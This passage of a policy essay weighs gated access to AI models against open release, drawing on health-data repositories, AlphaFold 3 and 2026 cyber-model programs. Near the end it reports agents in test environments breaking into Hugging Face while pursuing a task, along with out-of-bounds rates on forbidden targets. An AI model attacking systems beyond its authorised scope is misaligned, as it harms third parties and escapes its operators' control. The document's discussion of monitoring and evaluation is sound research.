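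In most cases, though, the difference in harm should make gating less burdensome. A leaked medical record violates someone's privacy as soon as a stranger reads it, whereas a model does harm only when someone uses it. A developer that keeps control of the weights can therefore block some requests and allow the rest. A linguist who wants to study how a chatbot handles sarcasm does not need the vetting designed for someone who works on viruses. Carter and Butchello would make tools at the lowest risk level available to everyone, and they expect relatively few to belong in the top two.

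The best reply is that useful and harmful requests can look the same. A tool that predicts how easily a new virus spreads could help one person develop a vaccine and another design a worse variant. The developer then has to judge the person as well as the request, and must make fewer mistakes. UK Biobank's known rate of serious misuse is about one in 1,700 projects. That rate could be unacceptable for a model if a single misuse might start an outbreak. Gating is therefore likely to hinder research less for most models than for health data, but more for the few most dangerous models.

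### A gatekeeper with something to lose

Unlike NIH and UK Biobank, AI developers sell products that an approved study might discredit. A researcher who suspects that a model gives dangerous advice may have to ask its developer for access. If the developer refuses, the public loses a study it particularly needs. Some researchers may also avoid critical topics to keep their access.

Commercial rivalry can also lead developers to keep even a description of a model secret, whereas dbGaP publishes summaries of its studies. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 gave no details of the model's size or training method, citing competition as well as safety. Eight of Bucknall and Trager's 12 interviewees raised the lack of such information. Bucknall and Trager also describe an author who attributed a model's behaviour to a particular training method, then learned after publication that the developer had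 apparently not used it.

Both problems make gating more harmful to science, but data repositories are not entirely neutral either. The Census Bureau accepts only projects that benefit its own programs. Bloomfield and colleagues cite complaints that NIH committees seemed to block disfavoured lines of research, and they argue that scientists' main funder should not also police them.

A developer could let someone else decide who gets access. Bucknall and Trager suggest a board independent of the company's own research. GovAI's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* raises the possibility of a trusted and neutral third party, though to decide which commercial applications to permit. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) calls on policymakers to create an independently mediated access program for researchers. It also asks developers to adopt safe harbour policies, which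 protect people from being punished for good-faith research.

An independent body would remove much of the conflict over who gets access, but the developer would still run the computers and decide how long to keep the model available. Adding another organisation could also lengthen the wait, unless it had to meet a deadline like the one Bloomfield and colleagues propose for decisions about pathogen data.

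### How long the material stays useful

UK Biobank's volunteers enrolled two decades ago, and researchers can learn more from their records as the study follows them into old age. AI models, by contrast, are soon overtaken. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive seven* reports an analysis by the research group Epoch AI of how long models have led its capabilities index. GPT-4 led for about a year. Since another model overtook it in February 2024, the lead has changed 17 times, and the median lead has lasted about seven weeks.

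Delay is a bigger problem for access to models than for access to data, because a newer model may take the lead while a researcher waits. Suppose she applies on the day a model takes the lead and waits 15 weeks, as at UK Biobank. If the model leads for the median time, she will get access eight weeks after another model has overtaken it. Even a two-week committee decision would take up more than a quarter of the model's time in the lead.

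This comparison overstates the loss, because a model can still be worth studying after another overtakes it. In 2023, researchers told Bucknall and Trager that most work on explaining models' internals used small models, since the methods could not yet handle the largest ones. Delay matters most when a study needs the most capable model, as with research on abilities that appear only in large models, which seven of the 12 interviewees mentioned.

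Research suffers more when a model is withdrawn than when newer models overtake it. A second team can request the exact version of a dbGaP dataset that the first team used, but if a developer withdraws a model whose weights it never released, no outsider can repeat the earlier experiments. Mozilla, like Bucknall and Trager, therefore asks developers to provide stable versions. Open weights avoid the problem because people keep their copies.

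A developer could also reduce the delay through registered access, approving a researcher once and letting her use each new model as it comes out. Most models have no consent terms to check, so this would be easier for a developer than for many health repositories.

### Using a model means more than analysing it

Researchers mostly analyse health records, but they may ask an AI model questions, train it further, watch its internal activity, switch parts of it off or build a new tool from it. For each of the 66 papers they reviewed, Bucknall and Trager recorded how the researchers had accessed the models they studied.

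| Research area | Model built in-house | Interface only | Open weights only | More than one route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment (making models behave as users want) | 11 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Evaluation (testing abilities and safety) | 5 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Interpretability (explaining how models work inside) | 14 | 0 | 9 | 2 |
| Robustness (coping with attacks and unfamiliar conditions) | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

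None of the 44 alignment and interpretability papers relied on an interface alone. Of the 18 papers by academics, ten used only open weights and five used only an interface. A gated access program that only let researchers query a model through an interface would therefore prevent much of this work by outsiders, even if it admitted every applicant.

The sample is not representative of AI research, because thirty of the papers came from a search of publications by five AI companies and laboratories, and the rest cited those papers. The figures also reflect only what researchers did with the access they had by April 2023, and a better interface could support more kinds of work.

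AI models are more like the engineered mice that economists have studied than like health records, because scientists use both models and mice as tools. Easier access to the mice brought in new researchers and new topics, and a gate that approves one defined project at a time would probably exclude some of both. The need to modify models therefore makes gating more harmful to research.

The main counterargument is that some researchers can do more through an interface than with a download. One academic told Bucknall and Trager that a project depended on fine-tuning, but the largest open models were too expensive and complicated to fine-tune. Carter and Butchello argue that interfaces can widen access because users need less technical skill and don't need to supply their own computers. But this benefit comes from hosting the model rather than vetting its users, and a company can host an open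 model too. Approved users of a gated model could share modified versions with one another, as dbGaP users can share derived data, to recover some of what they lose.

### When an open substitute exists

Nobody can download a rough equivalent of UK Biobank's half a million linked medical histories, but many gated AI models have open-weight alternatives. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the most capable open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. The gap is larger in some areas, such as cyber capabilities, where Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months. *How far behind are open models* suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so the average could be nearly eight months.

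Gating a model harms science less when competing open models exist, because researchers who cannot use the gated model can often do a similar study on an open one. Suppose a new model would lead to 100 studies if its developer released it and 90 if the developer gated it. If no outsider had access, researchers would still do 80 of them on an open model. Release therefore adds 20 studies and gated access adds 10. Gating preserves only half the benefit of release, but the loss is 10 studies, compared with 60 in the hospital example.

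Substitutes do not help with every question, however. Someone who wants to know whether a particular company's chatbot is safe has to test that chatbot. The Celera genes also show that research can suffer even when scientists know a free substitute is coming.

This argument is also weaker when applied to every developer. Open rivals exist because some developers release their weights. If all of them gated their models, researchers would lose those alternatives, and gating would hinder research far more than when one company does it alone.

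People who want to cause harm can also use openly available rival models, so gated access may delay misuse by only a few months. *The time window before biological AI spreads* calls for governing biological models during that interval and says evaluations made then should consider what a model could do with additional biological data.

### Gating the training data instead

Bloomfield and colleagues propose restricting some of the data used to train biological models. This is closer to what repositories already do, although the purpose is still to prevent misuse. They sort biological data into five tiers. The lowest tier contains the vast majority of the data and has no restrictions. The highest covers data that could be used to train a model to predict or design virus variants that spread more easily, cause worse disease or evade immunity better than known natural strains. Researchers would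 use data from the top two tiers inside secure environments, and they could not take out the weights of models trained there on high-hazard data.

If restricting access to data worked, developers could release more models openly, because people who wanted to retrain them for harm would lack the necessary data. The restrictions would affect the few researchers who need those data, but not most users of the models. According to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), more than 100 researchers have endorsed governing certain biological data like sensitive health records.

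*The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (National Academies, 2025) warns that keeping large amounts of data out of AI training is impractical and more likely to hinder research. The tiers partly address this concern because they leave most data open. The rules would also apply only to newly created data, and Bloomfield and colleagues would lift them for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. But the tiers may not restrict the right data. The upper tiers focus on data about how viruses behave, such as laboratory measurements of how well they evade immunity, yet some models already predict viral fitness from genetic sequences alone.

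The administrators of such a scheme would face the same access problems as data repositories. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine development, plans to control access to the data and tools in an AI system for pandemic preparedness. It considers giving responsible users worldwide access a key challenge, and wants to set clear, objective criteria in advance. Criteria that depend on the applicant's employer, like those at dbGaP and UK Biobank, could exclude capable scientists at newer or poorer institutions.

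## What the record implies for research on gated models

Nobody appears to have measured how much research a gated AI model supports compared with the same model released openly. The record of the data repositories allows a rough estimate, because it shows how gating reduces research. Some researchers never get access, the others have to wait, and the rules then prevent some of the analyses they had planned.

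### A rough estimate

The formula below is an illustration, not an established method:

share of open-baseline research kept = share of would-be users admitted × share of project time left after waiting × share of planned analyses allowed.

Suppose 70% of the researchers who would use an open model get access to the gated one. They wait two months of a two-year project, which leaves 22 of 24 months, and their form of access supports 80% of the analyses they planned. The share of research that still gets done is 0.7 × 22/24 × 0.8, or about 0.51, so the gate prevents roughly half of it. If the wait falls to three days and 90% get access, the share rises to about 0.72.

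Most of that gain comes from admitting more people. Higher admission alone would raise the share to 0.66, and the shorter wait alone would raise it only to 0.56. For a six-month project, the shorter wait helps more. The original gate would keep 0.37 of the research, because a two-month wait uses up a third of the time. Cutting the wait to three days would raise that to 0.55, compared with 0.48 for admitting 90%.

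The repositories provide good figures only for the wait. If the wait were UK Biobank's 15 weeks instead of two months, the two-year project would keep 0.48. UK Biobank's 99% approval rate cannot be used as the first term because it leaves out people who never applied. None of the three repositories appears to record how many planned analyses its rules prevent.

The formula covers research by people outside the developer. Its result equals the share of the benefit of release that the gate preserves, provided they could do none of this research without the model. If they could do some of it on a rival open model, the gate prevents less research than the formula suggests.

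#### What the formula leaves out

Spillovers could push the true share up or down. Economists near a census center published more even if they never used the data, so researchers without access to a gated model may still learn from those who have it. But people who download an open model can publish modified versions for others to build on, which isn't possible with a gated model if the terms of access forbid sharing.

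Projects also differ in quality. Suppose 10 out of 100 would-be users would produce half of the valuable research, and the gate admits all 10 of them along with 60 of the other 90. That gate admits 70% of the people but keeps about 83% of the value. A gate that admits the same number by job title may keep less than 70% of the value, especially if it turns away newcomers with unusual ideas.

The three terms depend on one another. A long wait discourages people from applying, so it lowers admission as well as project time. The people who want to do the most with a model may also be the least likely to get in. Suppose half the would-be users want only to ask the model questions, and the gate admits 90% of them and allows everything they planned. The other half want to retrain the model, and the gate admits 50% of them and allows 60% of their plans. The average admission rate is still 70% and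 the average share of plans allowed is still 80%, but with a two-month wait the true share is 0.55, while the formula gives 0.51. If the gate instead admitted more of the people whose plans it mostly forbids, the formula would overstate the share.

### What each kind of research needs

The third term depends heavily on what researchers want to do. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, listed which techniques work with each form of access. Black-box access means sending inputs and reading outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gave each word. White-box access covers everything inside the model, including its weights and its activations (the numbers it computes while running).

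Their table lists ten techniques for examining a model itself. Black-box access is enough for four: standard test sets and three ways of searching for inputs that make the model fail. A fifth needs the model's output probabilities. The other five, which include fine-tuning and tracing how the model reaches an answer, need deeper access.

Researchers don't need a copy of the weights for any of the ten. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which outsiders run whatever they like on the model but cannot copy its parameters. This would work much like a hosted data platform, and in principle researchers could use nearly all the techniques on a gated model that they can use with open weights.

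*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside teams testing models for dangerous abilities often still have only black-box access, though some can now also read the model's written reasoning. The technology for deeper access also has limits. The secure enclaves the paper discusses, for example, require all parties to be online at the same time.

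#### Using a model as a scientific tool

A biologist who wants a protein's structure, or a security researcher looking for flaws in a program, often needs only to submit inputs and receive results. An interface can support most of this work if it accepts the inputs the researcher needs and handles enough of them. It fails when the developer limits the range of inputs or the model refuses the request.

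#### Testing a model's behaviour

Safety tests also start with queries. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit, because it lets the auditor see how the actual system behaves and use the same test on models of any design.

Casper and colleagues accept that queries are useful but object that nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Black-box testers also cannot separate the model from the filters around it. If a chatbot refuses to answer a dangerous question, the model may lack the knowledge or a filter may have blocked the answer, and someone who later removes the filter would find out which. Testers can partly solve this problem with queries alone if the developer provides a version without filters or refusals, so the two positions are closer than the titles suggest.

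Time is often the tighter limit. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. Both had already gained access. If a thorough evaluation takes 20 working days and the developer allows five, the second term of the formula is 0.25 even with no wait.

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access. The first combines queries with minimal information about the model and might suit a minor update. The second adds some internal access and substantial information, for a model with a significant jump in ability. The third provides full internal access and comprehensive information, for cases such as a release decision that depends on the results. They believe these levels match three standards in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate"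 access without defining the term.

#### Studying or changing a model's internals

Researchers who want to explain how a model works, or alter it, can do almost nothing with queries alone. They need the weights or de facto white-box access. The papers that Bucknall and Trager sampled support this.

The table applies the formula to the three kinds of work, with an assumed 70% admission rate and two-month wait for each. The project lengths and the shares of analyses allowed are invented.

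| Kind of work | Project length | Analyses allowed: queries only | Research kept | Analyses allowed: hosted access to internals | Research kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using the model as a tool | 24 months | 90% | 58% | 95% | 61% |
| Testing its behaviour | 6 months | 70% | 33% | 90% | 42% |
| Studying or changing its internals | 24 months | 10% | 6% | 80% | 51% |

On these assumptions, hosted access to internals would help the last group a great deal and the first group little. Behaviour testers would gain more from a shorter wait than from deeper access. With only query access and a three-day wait, they would keep 48%.

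### AlphaFold 3

AlphaFold 3 is a useful case because outsiders could first use it only through a website and later got the weights. The model predicts the structures of proteins and other biological molecules and how they fit together. Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs released it in May 2024 with a paper in *Nature* and a free website, but without code or weights.

The server supported ordinary use of the model as a tool, but it had gaps. Google DeepMind notes in the code's documentation that the server handles a more limited set of ligands, the smaller molecules that bind to a protein. A chemist could not use the server to test a compound outside that set. Outside researchers also could not study or retrain the model.

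Scientists protested, as GEN's *AlphaFold 3 Angst* reported, and the companies said they were working on an academic release within six months. The dispute was not mainly about danger. John Jumper, a senior author of the paper, reportedly said the companies had consulted more than 50 experts and concluded that the benefits to science far outweighed the added biosecurity risk.

Google released the AlphaFold 3 code and weights for academic use on 11 November 2024, according to its *AlphaFold 3 predicts the structure and interactions of all of life's molecules*. Researchers have to request the weights through a form, Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3*, which states that the decision is at Google's "sole discretion" and that Google aims to reply in two to three business days. Only non-commercial organisations, or people working on their behalf, may use the weights and their output, and only for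 non-commercial purposes, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use*.

By the formula, a two-year academic project that needed the weights and was ready at launch lost six months, leaving 75% of its time. A project that began after the release would lose almost none, if Google DeepMind met its target. Company scientists still had no access, regardless of how quickly Google DeepMind replied. The formula predicts small losses for academics after November 2024 and a strong incentive for everyone else to find a substitute.

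Substitutes did appear. Chai Discovery, a start-up, released a similar model, Chai-1, in September 2024, and researchers at MIT followed in November with Boltz-1, whose licence permits commercial use. These releases support the prediction about companies only weakly. Chai-1 came out before Google DeepMind's weights, so it cannot have been a response to the terms attached to them, and scientists rebuild important models for other reasons, such as to retrain them.

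Usage figures would not show how much research gated access itself preserved either. The AlphaFold 3 paper has thousands of citations, but these come from people who used the server, people who obtained the weights and people who only compared a rival model with it. A scientist whom Google DeepMind refused could also turn to a reproduction such as Boltz-1, so research on protein structure could flourish even if many applicants were refused. Estimating how much of that research depended on gated access would require the number of applicants and refusals, and a record of which model each paper used.

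AlphaFold 3 also says little about more dangerous models. A developer can answer in three days when it sees little risk in saying yes.

### Restricted cyber models in 2026

The best-documented restricted releases of 2026 concern cybersecurity, where the same model can help people repair software flaws or exploit them. OpenAI and Anthropic run the largest programs. Neither appears to have published an admission rate, a measured waiting time or a count of the research that approved outsiders have produced, although they have published information relevant to all three.

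#### Who gets in and how long they wait

OpenAI's Daybreak program has a Blue tier for common defensive work and a Red tier for approved users who test attacks. *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (OpenAI, 2026) reports thousands of defenders across 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces but omits the number of applicants, so the admission rate could be 90% or 10%.

GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, launched in September with its most advanced cyber abilities restricted. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) reports that a version of Astra trained for security research went to select Daybreak Red customers on 5 November, with the rest of that tier to follow over the coming weeks. OpenAI was also extending early access to Astra itself to more organisations and to individual researchers through Daybreak Blue.

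Anthropic began its restricted program, Project Glasswing, in April with about 50 organisations and added about 150 in June, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries* (2026). In October it merged Glasswing into a Cyber Verification Program with three tiers. The waiting times in the table come from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. The test results come from Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) and ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026).

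| Access | Who can apply | Target for a decision | Success on simulated cyber operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the program | No application | None | 0 of 50 trials |
| Defense | Organisations and individuals | Two days | 4 of 50 |
| Red Team | Organisations only | Two weeks, but reviews are taking longer | 34 of 50 |
| Specialized | Organisations only, with US government involvement in the review | None set | 67.6%, from tests without safeguards |

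A two-day wait would be negligible in most projects, but two days is a target, and Anthropic acknowledges that demand has already pushed Red Team reviews past their own target. Access may also come some time after approval. Customers who use Anthropic's Mythos models through a cloud provider wait about five more business days, which brings the total to roughly nine calendar days.

Academic researchers may have trouble reaching the higher tiers. Universities and individuals can apply for Defense Access. For Red Team Access, Anthropic lists the evidence it wants from companies' in-house teams, testing firms and government teams, but it has no category for a university lab that studies attacks. Such a lab might qualify as an in-house team, though it would have to document a security program designed for an operating business.

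#### What approved users can do

The test results in the table show that approval alone reveals little about what a model will do. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 8% of the trials under Defense Access, and under Red Team Access it did about as well as it did with no safeguards. The 8% figure is partly intentional, because the test involves planning and carrying out multistage operations, which Defense Access does not cover.

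OpenAI's figures differ just as sharply between tiers. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models responded to requests for advanced security work, such as bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol responded to 1.5% of them with its normal safeguards and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available under Daybreak Red, responded to 95%.

These percentages approximate the formula's third term. A researcher whose plan consisted entirely of such requests would keep at most 2% of it under Daybreak Blue, however quickly OpenAI approved her. But OpenAI chose difficult requests for this internal test, and most defenders do different work. Getting a response also doesn't guarantee a successful analysis.

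Some users think the lower tiers allow too little. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models. In November, some researchers told TechCrunch that Daybreak Blue's limits put them behind attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026). If they are right, the limits hinder honest users more than the people they target. Nobody has published a count of the work those users gave up.

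#### What the programs have produced

Glasswing's partners reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their own systems between April and July. That is reasonable evidence that gated access achieved more than no access would have, but it comes from only 33 reports, and the partners sorted their findings differently. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, but the company has a commercial interest in a large number. The totals also do not show what the same teams would have found with models already on sale.

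OpenAI's best-known result, the discovery of 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser, belongs to the closed baseline because IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* attributes it to OpenAI's own researchers. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated the flaws and has fixed many of them, so the evidence doesn't come only from OpenAI. The result shows what the model can do for its developer, but it doesn't measure what outside researchers achieve with gated access.

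Vulnerability counts are also a poor measure of science. A team can find a thousand flaws by repeating a known method, while one paper on why programmers keep making a certain mistake could prevent many more. These programs exist to secure software, and their records may never show how much general knowledge they produce.

### Designing a gate that keeps more research

Developers can avoid several losses that the data repositories experienced. The easiest improvement is to vet people once, as a researcher passport does, instead of requiring yearly renewals as dbGaP does. The cyber programs have moved in this direction. An organisation that applies to Daybreak through one OpenAI product gets approval for the others, and Anthropic plans for its tiers to cover its future models.

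Vetting researchers once doesn't stop other people from using their accounts. The people who reportedly took UK Biobank's records used approved colleagues' accounts. Developers of gated models therefore need to keep checking who is logged in. OpenAI began requiring hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts in September 2026, though an owner could still lend the key to a colleague.

Developers should also publish waiting times, measured from the first form to the first usable session. At dbGaP, the committees' own times left out most of the wait. A useful report would give the median and the slowest tenth, and include applicants who withdrew or were refused. Targets such as Anthropic's help applicants, but only measured times would show whether delays are using up the period in which a model is worth studying.

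Output checks need to work before outside researchers get access. UK Biobank had to build its check while researchers were locked out. For a hosted model, the developer has to decide in advance which internal results researchers may export. Charnock and colleagues cite work in which researchers used the probabilities behind a model's answers to infer details of its architecture.

Models that act on their own need a check that datasets don't. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's test environments broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while pursuing an assigned task. A researcher who passes every background check could still cause damage if the model attacks a system she never authorised it to touch. Riley reports that OpenAI tested for this by placing easy but forbidden targets around an assigned one. GPT-5.6-Cyber went out of bounds in 5.51% of runs. GPT-6 Cyber did so in 0.07%,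 and in none once OpenAI added safety instructions. OpenAI designed and ran the test itself, so outsiders should repeat it. Even 0.07% is about seven runs in 10,000, so there is reason to monitor the model's actions as they happen as well as its written answers.

Gated access also needs a plan for closures. If the two-year project in the first estimate lost another seven months to a shutdown like UK Biobank's in 2026, only 15 of its 24 months would remain, and the share of research kept would fall from 0.51 to 0.35. A developer could limit the disruption by letting safe analyses finish, stating the conditions for reopening and extending projects by the full length of the closure. It could also keep a frozen copy of each model with a second host, so that a fault in one system does not cut off every researcher. Frozen copies would also give researchers the stable versions that Mozilla asks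 for.

Many rejections at dbGaP result from clerical mistakes that applicants can correct, and automated identity checks create new opportunities for error. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days, which is faster than waiting for UK Biobank's quarterly appeals committee, but Anthropic's guidance describes no separate appeal. In a user-forum thread about OpenAI, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a reply that appears to come from the company's support staff said that verification "does not support retries or appeals". The user answered that the website kept telling him to retry. In another thread, *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, a user described losing approved access after one day without explanation.

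Forum complaints are unverified and don't show how often the problems they describe occur. But applicants who reapply can fix only the mistakes they can see. A developer has a stake in whether someone gets to test its product for faults, so appeals against its refusals should go to a person outside the company who can read the reasons and overturn the decision.
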